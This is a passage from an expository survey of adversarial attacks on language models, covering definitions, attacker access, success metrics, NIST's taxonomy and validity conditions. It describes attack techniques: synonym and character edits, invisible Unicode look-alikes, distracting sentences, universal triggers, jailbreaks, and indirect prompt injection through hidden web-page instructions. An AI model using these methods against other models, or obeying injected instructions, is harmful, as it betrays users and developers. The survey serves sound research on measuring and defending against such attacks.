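# Adversarial attacks on language models: what counts as one, who makes it, and how its validity is checked

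## Attacking a language model through its input: the basic terms

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to classify, interpret or produce language. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding inputs that make such a model fail. These inputs are called adversarial examples, and the model under attack is called the target model. Researchers define adversarial examples in several competing ways, but the usual idea is that a person reading the input can still tell what the right response would be, so the fault lies with the model.

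Some attackers have practical aims, such as getting spam past a filter. Researchers mostly attack models to learn about them. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) argues that a model can score well on an ordinary test by relying on shallow patterns that hold for most of its questions. Inputs that break those patterns expose the weakness, and developers can then train the model on them to make it more robust.

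### Four kinds of target

A sentiment classifier labels the opinion in a passage positive or negative. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a classifier built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When an attack program replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the label changed to negative with 100% confidence, although the praise is the same.

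An entailment model takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 sentence pairs. They showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photograph (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). In one pair, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". An attacker might reword either sentence so that the implication still holds but the model gives the pair a different label. Bowman and colleagues collected labels from five people for each of about a tenth of the pairs, and all five agreed on only 58% of those. When people disagree about the right label, it is hard to show that a model got it wrong.

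Jia and Liang attacked question-answering systems that take a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question, and pick out the words in the paragraph that answer it. One paragraph was about the Super Bowl, and the question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The system correctly answered John Elway. Jia and Liang then added a final sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in an invented "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

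The fourth target, a chat assistant, has no fixed list of answers. Its developers want it to help with most requests but decline some, such as a request for help building a phishing website, a fake site that collects passwords. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses such a request to illustrate an attacker's goal. The attack succeeds if the assistant complies. Because there is no answer key, a person or another program has to judge whether it did.

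One kind of model can do all four jobs. A large language model like those behind chat assistants can also classify sentiment, judge entailment and answer questions about a paragraph.

### What the attacker can reach, and what the attacker wants

Developers first train a model on data and then deploy it on new inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses this division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, for example by adding doctored examples to the data. In an evasion attack, the attacker manipulates the input to the finished model without changing the model itself. Backdoor attacks often combine the two, with the attacker planting a pattern in the training data and later putting the same pattern into an input to trigger an error. This section covers attacks that manipulate only the input of a finished model.

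Such attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture (the layout of its computations) and its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). This knowledge is useful mainly because it gives the attacker access to gradients, which show how the model's error would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. NIST's definition of a white-box attack requires full knowledge, but *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) calls an attack white-box if it uses some of this information.

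Outsiders often can't realistically get white-box access, but developers can use it to test a model against the worst case. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider can do, though the amount of access varies. Some systems return a confidence score with each answer, which an attacker can use to check whether an edit has brought the model closer to a mistake. Others return only the answer. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested three spam-filtering phone apps by sending messages from a newly registered SIM card and recording by hand whether each app flagged them. A spammer facing those apps would learn only whether each message was flagged.

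An attacker can also prepare an attack without using the target model. NIST describes the usual method, known as transfer. The attacker builds a substitute model, uses full white-box access to it to make adversarial examples, and then tries them on the target. This works because different models tend to make similar mistakes.

In Jia and Liang's experiments, most of the harm required no access to the model, though a few queries per question added to it. For each paragraph, they had a small pool of distracting sentences that crowdworkers had approved as grammatical and compatible with the correct answer. They measured performance by F1, a score out of 100 for the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. Adding a random sentence from the pool, which required no access, lowered the average score of four systems from about 76 to about 43. Trying every sentence on the system and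 keeping the most damaging one lowered it to about 31.

Attackers also differ in what they count as success. Let x be the original input, y its correct label, x′ the adversarial example and f the target model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so that f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer y′ that the attacker chose beforehand, so that f(x′) = y′. For the soccer pair, an untargeted attacker would accept either "neutral" or "contradiction", while a targeted attacker might accept only "contradiction". Targeted attacks are therefore generally harder. Zhang and colleagues note that the distinction disappears when there are only two labels, because a sentiment classifier that is wrong about a positive review can only label it negative.

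The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks is less clear when the output is free text. Morris and colleagues mention an attack on a translation system that aims to change every word of the translation. It resembles an untargeted attack because it doesn't aim for a specific translation, but its goal is much stricter than causing any error. Attacks on chat assistants are usually closer to targeted attacks, since the attacker wants help with a particular request, not just a bad reply.

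### From pictures to text

Text was an early target of adversarial attacks. NIST traces attacks on simple spam filters to 2004. But the term "adversarial examples" and most of the research that followed came from work on images.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change r that would make it give a wrong label l of their choosing. In symbols, f(x + r) = l, where f is the network's classification and x is the picture as a list of pixel values. They approximated the smallest r because finding it exactly is hard. They got a well-known image classifier to label a varied set of pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by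 eye. Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of the altered pictures, which is the basis of the transfer method.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster method. It uses the gradient to work out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or slightly darker would increase the model's error, then changes every pixel by the same tiny amount ε, each in the direction that increases the error. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable to this because they behave enough like a simple model that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, changing every input by ε in its worst direction shifts the sum by εmn. No single pixel changes by more than ε, but the total shift grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large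 for a photograph.

The result can be two pictures that look the same to a person but that the model classifies differently. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda, which the network labels correctly, and a seemingly identical copy, which it labels incorrectly. Because people can't see any difference between the two, the correct label must be the same for both.

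An attacker cannot change text by tiny amounts in the way that a pixel can be made very slightly brighter, because no word lies a fraction of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". Models do turn words into lists of numbers, and an attacker with white-box access can compute how to adjust those numbers, but Zhang and colleagues explain that the adjusted numbers generally do not correspond to any word. The attacker therefore has to swap, add or remove whole characters or words, which a reader can see. The documentation page TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* concludes that two texts cannot be truly indistinguishable unless they are the same text. (NLP is natural language processing, and TextAttack is the software library that Morris and colleagues built.) Jia and Liang observe that changing one word of a paragraph may also alter its meaning drastically. If it does, a different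 answer from the model may not be a mistake.

Two strings can look alike to a reader but differ to a computer, which stores each character as a numerical code. Some codes produce nothing visible on the screen, and others produce near-copies of familiar letters, such as the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a". Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, found that one such hidden change could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models, and that three were enough to break most of them. To check whether such changes survive outside the laboratory, Salman and colleagues sent test messages to an Android phone and an iPhone. The invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact and displayed identically on both phones, but a control code that reverses the order in which text appears did not survive sending.

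The exception covers only changes to the encoding that leave the wording the same to a reader. Boucher and colleagues recommend cleaning the input before the model receives it, as conventional software already does. If the attacker changes the wording itself, the two texts look different, and the attacker needs some other reason to claim that the model should still give the original answer.

### Counting successes

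Two measures recur in this research, and a run documented in TextAttack shows how they relate. The target was a sentiment classifier for film reviews built on an LSTM, a type of neural network common before current language models. The attack, DeepWordBug, makes small character edits to the words that most affect the classifier's decision.

The run began with 200 reviews. The classifier got 43 of them wrong before anyone had tampered with them, so its ordinary accuracy was 157 out of 200, or 78.5%. TextAttack leaves such errors alone, because an input that already fools the model needs no attack. It attacked the other 157 reviews, succeeding on 128 and failing on 29. (The documentation at one point refers to "157 successful attacks", but that is the number of attempts.)

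The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that make the target model fail: 128 out of 157, or 81.5%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly at first and still classifies correctly after the attack: 29 out of 200, or 14.5%. The two have different denominators, but a simple formula connects them:

accuracy under attack = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

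Accuracy under attack is the original accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that survive the attack, which here is 0.785 × 0.185, or 0.145. A classifier that started at 95% accuracy and had the same attack success rate would end at about 17.5%, so the two measures can diverge when the models compared differ in quality. The success rate measures only how easily correct answers flip, while accuracy under attack also counts mistakes the model would have made anyway.

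How much an attack changes the text and how many queries it needs also matter. Successful attacks in this run changed 15.5% of the words on average, roughly three words in a review of typical length, and needed about 33 queries to the classifier. An attacker allowed to change half the words would presumably succeed more often, but the edited reviews would be less likely to express the same opinion as the originals. The 81.5% success rate also assumes that all 128 edited reviews still deserve their original labels.

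Both figures also depend on the attack used. Morris and colleagues ran several attacks on another LSTM sentiment classifier, whose ordinary accuracy was 77.3%. Its accuracy fell to 59.0% under an attack that imitates typing errors, 23.5% under DeepWordBug and 2.2% under TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. By the formula above, the success rates were about 24%, 70% and 97%.

Counting successes is even harder for chat assistants. The LSTM always gives the same text the same label, but an assistant usually picks its words partly at random, so a request that it declines once may succeed on a later try. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the attack success rate for assistants is the share of goals met, where a goal might be one harmful request, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If a single try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success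 in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% when p is 1% and K is 392.

The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two attack methods on the same assistant, in which one method scored 89% and the other 31%. The first method was scored on the most promising of 392 responses to each request and the second on a single response, so the gap between the scores cannot show which method is more effective.

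## What makes an input an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack on a language model succeeds when someone crafts an input, the input is valid, and it makes the model misbehave. Researchers disagree about all three conditions. Goodfellow (2018) observes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the field has no standard definition of an adversarial example, a term he coined while co-writing the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) quotes eleven definitions from earlier work. Some require that people be unable to notice the change to the input, while others require only that the attacker built the input to make the model perform badly.

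### A broad definition and a narrow one

The broadest definition in common use, from OpenAI's blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), covers any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopted it because papers on security had come to study mainly small changes to inputs that a model already handled correctly, a restriction that few real attackers face. In their view, an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, even if the input itself is not special.

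Goodfellow, who worked on both texts, explains that under this broad definition an adversarial example is an attempt to cause a mistake, whether or not the model makes one. If only successful attempts counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. The attacker also doesn't need to alter anything. Goodfellow took a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading image model tagged it only as "material". The photograph counts as an adversarial example because Goodfellow had looked for a setting strange enough to fool the model.

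*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 survey, uses a much narrower definition. The attacker must start from an original example that the model processes as expected, and the altered version must make the model fail in the way the attacker planned. This rules out the apple, text written from scratch and failed attempts. TextAttack avoids this conflict by calling edits "adversarial perturbations" and treating them as one kind of adversarial example.

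Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, express the narrow definition in a form that a program can check. F is the target model, x is an input it handles correctly, and x_adv is the edited version. The goal function G(F, x_adv) is true if the model does what the attacker wanted, such as giving any wrong label. Each constraint C_i(x, x_adv) is true if the edited text stands in some required relation to the original. The attack succeeds only if all of these are true:

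G(F, x_adv), C_1(x, x_adv), …, C_n(x, x_adv)

They sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with a change to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates a constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" violates one on grammar. Garbling several words violates a limit on how many characters may differ. Opening the line with "Am I gonna" violates a constraint on suspicion, since readers would guess that someone had tampered with the line.

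The constraints on an attack depend on the attacker's situation. A student trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker has to keep the grammar correct. Someone distributing pirated PDFs doesn't need to hide the alterations from readers, who know about them and don't mind. Constraints on meaning usually keep the correct answer the same, but Morris and colleagues describe an exception. If a model has to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct answer.

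Every constraint C_i(x, x_adv) compares two texts, so the notation does not cover a text that an attacker writes from scratch, because there is no original x to compare it with. The constraints would have to apply to the new text alone, for example by requiring that readers agree on the right response to it.

### Which answer the model should have given

The goal function does not define what counts as a wrong answer. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three tests that researchers use. Let f(x) and f(x′) be the model's answers to the original and edited inputs, and c(x) and c(x′) the correct answers.

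- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The model's answer has changed.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The model's new answer is wrong for the original input.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model's new answer is wrong for the edited input.

All three give the same result if the model was right before the edit and the edit doesn't change the correct answer. Otherwise their results can differ, as in these cases, where a film review is either positive or negative.

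| Case | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right at first; edit keeps the correct label; model's label flips | Success | Success | Success |
| Model right at first; edit reverses the correct label; model's label flips too | Success | Success | Failure |
| Model right at first; edit reverses the correct label; model's label stays the same | Failure | Failure | Success |
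| Model wrong at first; edit keeps the correct label; model's label flips | Success | Failure | Failure |

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region test because only it guarantees that the model is wrong about the altered input. Even a perfect classifier would fail the prediction-change test if an attacker rewrote a positive review as a negative one and the classifier correctly changed its label. They also found that the tests sometimes gave significantly different results for how easily an attacker could defeat a classifier on the same simple learning problem.

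The error-region test is also the hardest to apply. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually have no label for the edited input, and uses the corrupted-instance test instead. Goodfellow describes the standard workaround in image research, which is to copy the original's label and limit the edit so that the label still holds. The limit is meant to keep the label certain, not to hide the edit, so Goodfellow recommends making it as loose as possible without changing the label. Constraints on meaning serve the same purpose for text. The formula given earlier for an untargeted attack, f(x′) ≠ y, is the corrupted-instance test, and it identifies real mistakes only when the edit preserves the label.

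### Adversarial gain

Henderson and colleagues proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a ratio, which they call adversarial gain. It divides the change in the model's output by the change in its input:

gain = D_out(φ_out(f(x)), φ_out(f(x_adv))) / D_in(φ_in(x), φ_in(x_adv))

Each φ converts a text or an output into a form that a program can compare, usually a list of numbers, and each D measures the distance between two such forms. A small edit that causes a large change in the output has a high gain.

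In one example from Henderson and colleagues, a reviewer calls a film "as lively and as fun as it is unapologetically dumb". An attack replaced "dumb" with "ineffective", and the classifier went from 99% confidence in one label to 99% confidence in the other. The outputs were 0.64 apart and the inputs were 0.13 apart, so the gain, which is the ratio of these distances, was about 4.9. For pairs of ordinary reviews, the gain averaged 0.85. In another example, the attack added the words "cram cheesy" to a favourable review and flipped the label, but the gain was only 1.34. Henderson and colleagues take the lower gain as a sign that the new words may have changed the review's meaning, in which case the classifier may have been right to change its label.

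Gain can be computed without knowing the correct answer, and it works for summaries and translations as well as labels. It allows edits of any size. For a text written from scratch, Henderson and colleagues suggest using the nearest known examples in place of an original. But a high gain does not prove that the model made a mistake, and gain is only as reliable as the distance measures used to compute it. Adding the words "fiorentino brio" to one review registered as no change, which made the gain infinite. In a test on news summaries, an edit that registered as almost no change produced a gain of about 4,694, mostly because Henderson and colleagues had added a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The average gain for attacks on the sentiment classifier was 13.75, but its confidence interval ran from −1.93 to 25.32, which includes the average for ordinary reviews.

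*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a more recent study of chat assistants, estimates an attacker's effort from the amount of computation the attack needs. It still scores each attack as a success or a failure, but recommends that future studies weigh how harmful the result is and how much the attacker gains from it.

### NIST's definitions for two kinds of system

The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines attacks differently for predictive and generative AI. For predictive systems such as sentiment classifiers, it uses a version of the narrow definition, in which an adversarial example is a "modified testing sample" that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave.

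One way to classify attacks on generative systems, such as chat assistants, is by how the input reaches the model. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user and submits the input. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the input in something the system will read, such as a web page. In both cases, the input doesn't have to be an altered version of an original text.

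They also classify attacks by the attacker's aim. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's access to the system, and a privacy compromise exposes restricted information. An integrity violation makes the system work against its intended objectives. Misuse enablement, a category they use only for generative AI, means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack with that aim. The 2024 edition called this category "abuse", and Vassilev told SC Media that the new name was meant to cover a wider range of exploits (*NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, 2025).

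NIST (2025) planned to update the taxonomy every year, but in mid-November 2026 its website still listed the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues, with only correction notes added.

The definitions compare as follows.

| Definition | Needs an original text? | Needs an attacker? | Needs the model to fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition, as in Gilmer and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
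| Goal function and constraints, Morris and colleagues | Yes, one the model handles correctly | Not in the formula | Yes |
| Adversarial gain, Henderson and colleagues | Yes, or a similar known text | Not in the formula | A matter of degree |
| Adversarial example in predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct prompting attack in generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

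### Does the sender's intent matter?

Suppose a customer mistypes a word in a favourable review and a classifier labels it negative. The broad definition excludes this because nobody designed the typo to cause a mistake. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude failures that occur without an adversary. But TextAttack includes attacks that imitate human typing errors, so an attack program could produce the same string as the customer. The goal function and constraints would give the same result for both, since they don't take into account who made the edit.

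One objection to counting intent is that the same string would be an attack from one sender and not from another, although the model does the same thing with it both times. An engineer reading the logs could not tell the two cases apart. It seems odd for a fact about a model's weakness to depend on what the sender was thinking.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a bank's program that refuses an applicant a loan. She reapplies, claiming two more pets than she has, and the program approves her. An applicant who really had that many pets could submit an identical form.

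Freiesleben offers a way to define adversarial examples without relying on intent. The bank could explain its refusal by finding the smallest change that would have led to approval, such as an extra €5,000 in salary and one fewer outstanding loan. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and the same calculation can produce either an explanation or an attack. It looks for an input x′ that minimises

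d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y_des)

The first term keeps x′ close to the original, the second pushes the model's output towards the desired answer y_des, and λ sets the balance between them. For Freiesleben, a central difference is that an adversarial example must make the model give a wrong answer, while a counterfactual explanation need not. Even so, the sender matters in the loan case. The dishonest applicant's finances have not changed, so neither has the right decision about her. To know whether the program made a mistake, the bank has to know whether the form is true, which it can't learn from the form alone.

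The main reply to the objection is that security depends on how senders behave. Goodfellow notes that ordinary testing assumes that inputs arrive independently and come from the same source as the training data. An attacker breaks both assumptions by seeking out unusual inputs and repeating one that works. A spam filter that misses one message in a thousand has an error rate of 0.1% on ordinary traffic, but 100% against a spammer who finds one of the missed messages and keeps sending it.

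The reply shows why a security team should care about intent, but not that the model has a different flaw when the sender is hostile. A developer who wants to fix the flaw can learn as much from the customer's typo as from the imitation. The two positions are compatible if "attack" describes how an input came to be sent and "failure" describes what the model did with it. An input is crafted if someone made or chose it in the hope that the model would fail. That person need not be malicious, since researchers attack their own models, and need not have written or edited anything, as the apple photograph shows.

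### When is an input valid?

A sentiment classifier given a string of gibberish will still label it positive or negative, because those are its only labels. Gibberish has no correct sentiment label, so neither output is a mistake, and the string is not a valid attack.

Gibberish can be a valid attack on a chat assistant. If a meaningless string makes the assistant produce instructions that it should withhold, the assistant has failed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast this with attacks on image classifiers. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, because the correct label changes with the picture. Researchers therefore limit how much an attacker can change the original picture. A harmful output from a chat assistant is unacceptable after any input, so there is no comparable reason to limit the input. Rando and colleagues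 also report that automated searches for attacks on language models typically produce gibberish.

An attacker may still have practical reasons to avoid gibberish, for example if a person will read the input first. Gilmer and colleagues set out five levels of restriction on what an attacker can submit, and the loosest allows any input. They also describe recordings that voice assistants interpret as commands but that are deliberately unintelligible to people.

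A review on which readers disagree raises a different problem, because it has more than one plausible label rather than none. Henderson and colleagues point out that when a sentence is on the border between two sentiments, a small edit may justify a new label. If half of readers call a review positive and half negative, a flip in the model's label does not prove that the model made a mistake. The model's confidence may still be wrong. It would be unreasonable for the model to go from 99% confidence in "positive" to 99% confidence in "negative" after a trivial edit to such a review. A measure of gain based on probabilities would distinguish that change from a drop from 51% to 49% confidence in "positive", but a test based only on labels would not.

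There can be a correct answer even when readers disagree. Goodfellow argues that human judgement is sometimes the best available guide to the truth, but that it can be wrong. For a review, the author's star rating might settle the matter. Without such evidence, the safest choice is to leave the review out when counting successful attacks.

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant why Australia moved its capital from Canberra to Sydney. The question has a false premise, but it is still valid because the assistant can correctly respond that the capital is still Canberra. An assistant that invents a reason has made a mistake. Under the broad definition, the question is an attack if the person asked it as a trap, but not if they were confused.

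The other definitions handle false-premise questions less well. The definition based on a goal function and constraints applies only if the attacker edited an earlier question that the model had answered correctly, and inserting a false premise would violate a constraint on meaning. The corrupted-instance test would compare the assistant's reply with the correct answer to the earlier question, which is irrelevant to the new one. The error-region test gives the right result if the model can reject the premise. The question-answering systems that Jia and Liang attacked could only pick out words from a paragraph, so they had no correct output for a false-premise question with no answer in the paragraph. In that case, the fault lies with the developer's choice of possible outputs.

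### Whose standard decides what is undesired?

Suppose a user openly asks a chat assistant for help building a phishing website, and the assistant helps. The assistant has broken its developer's policy, but it is less clear that the user attacked it. Vassilev and colleagues define jailbreaks as attempts to circumvent restrictions, and a plain request does not circumvent anything. Yet their discussion of attacks that extract information includes cases where a user gets private data simply by asking the model to repeat it. Under the broad definition, whether the request is an attack again depends on whether the user knew the assistant was supposed to refuse.

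Rando and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which a user supplies a harmful text and asks the assistant to repeat it. The output may be harmful, but the exchange reveals no meaningful new vulnerability. They conclude that defining an attack as "any input that leads to harmful content" is too loose, and that no universal standard exists to replace that definition.

One solution is to count compliance with a plain request as a failure of the model, but not as evidence that an attack method works. TextAttack treats reviews that a classifier gets wrong before any editing the same way. If an assistant complied with 20 of 100 forbidden requests when users asked plainly and 50 when an attacker disguised them, the disguise would have added 30 successes.

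The attacker's goal is not a reliable standard for what counts as undesired behaviour. Henderson and colleagues discuss an attack on a translation system that aimed to get the words "Hund sitzt" (German for "dog sits") into the output. The attack succeeded by changing an English sentence about a toddler cooking so that it mentioned a dog and the word "sit", which the system translated correctly.

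The natural standard for judging a classifier's or translator's output is the correct answer, but the standard for a chat assistant's refusals is usually its developer's policy, which differs between developers and can change. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that developers align their models to different objectives, and that some robustness benchmarks treat compliance with copyright as a security property. A model whose developer never trained it to withhold copyrighted text would do badly on such a benchmark even if it followed that developer's policy perfectly. Differences in attack success rates between models can therefore be partly due to differences in policy.

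The user's purpose is a third possible standard, and it can conflict with the developer's policy. A successful jailbreak gives the user what they wanted but violates that policy. In an indirect prompt injection, the user may be the victim. For example, an assistant asked to summarise a web page might follow an instruction that an attacker hid there. This fails the user, even if the developer's policy would have allowed the user to give that instruction.

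## Editing an existing text and writing a new one

An attacker who edits a text has to preserve some relation to the original, such as nearly the same wording or the same meaning. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, writes this as G(x, x̃) ≤ ε, where G measures the distance between the original x and the edited text x̃, and ε is the maximum distance allowed. This is one version of the constraint C(x, x_adv) in Morris and colleagues' definition. When there is no original, any condition has to concern the new text alone, and can be written V(x_new). For a film review, V might require that most readers call the review negative.

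Some conditions mention two texts but depend on only one. For example, if an edited review only has to share the sentiment of a negative original, any negative review passes, whichever one the attacker started from. If replacing the original with another text that has the same correct answer could never change the verdict on the attack text, the condition depends only on the attack text and is really V.

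### What changes when there is no original

An edited text usually keeps the original's label, a practice Gilmer and colleagues call "label propagation", so a program can try thousands of edits without anyone labeling them. A new text has no original to take a label from. Its writer can propose one, but someone else has to check it because the writer benefits if the model is wrong.

An attacker who writes a new text also has far more options than one who edits an existing text. With a 20-word review and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 200,000 ways to replace exactly one word. If each word has 50 acceptable synonyms and the attacker replaces three words, there are about 140 million possible edits. An attacker who can write any 20 words has 10^80 options. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the readable ones include reviews that could not be produced by repeatedly replacing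 words in the original with synonyms.

An attacker with more freedom can do anything a more restricted one can, so a model should never look safer against the freer attacker. When it does, Gilmer and colleagues call the result "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign that the evaluation was incomplete, for example because the search for attacks got stuck.

When an attack edits existing texts, its success rate is the share of originals that it edits successfully. In the TextAttack run described earlier, each of the 157 reviews counted as one attempt, however many edits the program tried on it. An attack that writes new texts has no set of originals to count, so the denominator could be the number of texts submitted, the number of writers or the number of goals, and these can give very different rates. Even the number of texts can be counted in two ways. If a writer's first nine drafts fail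 in private tests and the tenth succeeds when submitted, the success rate is 10% of all drafts or 100% of submitted ones.

An attacker who is free to choose the input may not need to craft anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs unchanged and hopes the model gets one wrong. The classifier in the TextAttack run mislabelled 43 of 200 untouched reviews (21.5%), so someone submitting five similar reviews at random would have about a 70% chance of at least one success.

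An edited text can also reveal an error when nobody knows the correct answer. If the original and edited texts have the same correct answer but the model answers them differently, at least one of its answers is wrong. A single new text can reveal an error only if someone knows the correct answer, and it doesn't show whether the model would have handled a similar text correctly.

A model can be completely consistent and still be wrong. A classifier that labels every review positive never changes its answer after an edit, but it is wrong about every negative review. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines two quantities: the model's ability to resist the worst attack in a permitted family, and how little its output distribution changes when the input changes slightly.

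### Five rules for the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker may submit and who chooses the starting point. They credit earlier spam research with a similar distinction between spammers who must get one particular message past a filter and those who will settle for any message that gets through.

Suppose a website uses a sentiment classifier to calculate the share of a film's reviews that are positive. An attacker wants the classifier to count a negative review as positive. One review reads, "The plot is dull and the jokes fall flat." The five rules would allow the following.

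| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | That review, with changes that no reader could detect | The same sentence, with a Cyrillic letter in place of the "a" in "flat" |
| Content-preserving perturbation | That review, with any changes that keep its content | "The p1ot is dull dull DULL and the jokes fall f-l-a-t" |
| Non-suspicious input | Any text that a reader would take for a real review | "My husband slept through the second half, and I envied him." |
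| Content-constrained input | Any text with the required content, here that the film is bad | "BAD FILM sunshine sunshine sunshine BAD FILM" |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | "lamp of of seventeen quietly" |

Both perturbation rules require comparing the submission with a review that the attacker did not choose. The other three rules apply only to the submission. The submission can mention the sleeping husband even though the original doesn't.

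The rules can't be ranked neatly from strict to loose. An indistinguishable edit always preserves the content, but an edit can preserve the content and still look very suspicious, like the one in the table. The remark about the husband looks natural but would not count as a content-preserving edit, since it leaves out the plot and the jokes.

The unconstrained example is gibberish, so it is not a valid attack on a classifier whose only labels are "positive" and "negative". But the website has wrongly counted the string as a review. If a classifier had a third label for texts that are not reviews and still labelled the string "positive" or "negative", the string would be a valid attack on it.

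Gilmer and colleagues think anyone who studies one of these rules for security reasons should be able to name at least one realistic situation where it applies. For non-suspicious inputs, they imagine banned visitors who disguise themselves to get past face-recognition cameras while guards watch for odd behaviour. The visitors can look like anyone, provided they look like real people with their faces uncovered. Email spam and malware are content-constrained because spam has to deliver its advertisement and malware has to keep working. A thief can show anything to a stolen phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation and found no compelling example.

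The disguise case also shows when a starting point counts as an original. Each visitor starts from a bare face, but Gilmer and colleagues say that this would matter only if the defender had seen it. The same applies to a spammer who rewords a draft until it gets through. The spammer has edited a text, but nobody else has seen the draft and the final message doesn't have to resemble it, so the message counts as a new input when its validity is judged.

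### Cases on the boundary

#### A distracting sentence

Jia and Liang write an example as a paragraph p, a question q and an answer a. Adding a distracting sentence s to the paragraph gives the new example (p + s, q, a). They require that a person reading the new paragraph still judge a to be the correct answer, and that the new example be close to the original. Only the second requirement depends on the original example.

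Their main method built the sentence in four steps. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program first changed key words, turning "ABC" into "NBC" and "domestic" into "foreign", so that the sentence would not answer the original question. It then picked a fake answer of the right grammatical type, "Central Park". Next, it used about 50 hand-written rules to combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, five crowdworkers each corrected the sentence, and three others vetted the results.

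The edit adds a claim to the paragraph, so it does not preserve the meaning exactly, though it preserves the answer. The result is best described as a perturbed paragraph that contains a newly written sentence.

Jia and Liang also gave the task to people, who did much better than the systems. The human F1 score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with a randomly chosen sentence and to 79.5 with the sentences chosen to fool the systems. Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger drop to ordinary mistakes, because the method keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a question, giving people up to five chances to make a mistake.

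The systems Jia and Liang tested could not distinguish a sentence that answered the question from one that merely shared words with the question. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability. An image classifier that changes its answer after an invisible edit has the opposite weakness, because it is too sensitive to a difference that doesn't matter.

#### A reusable phrase

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single phrase that would mislead a model when added to almost any input. They call it a universal trigger. Where an ordinary attack fits an edit to one text, theirs searches for the trigger t_adv that minimises the average loss over a whole set of texts t:

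E[L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t))]

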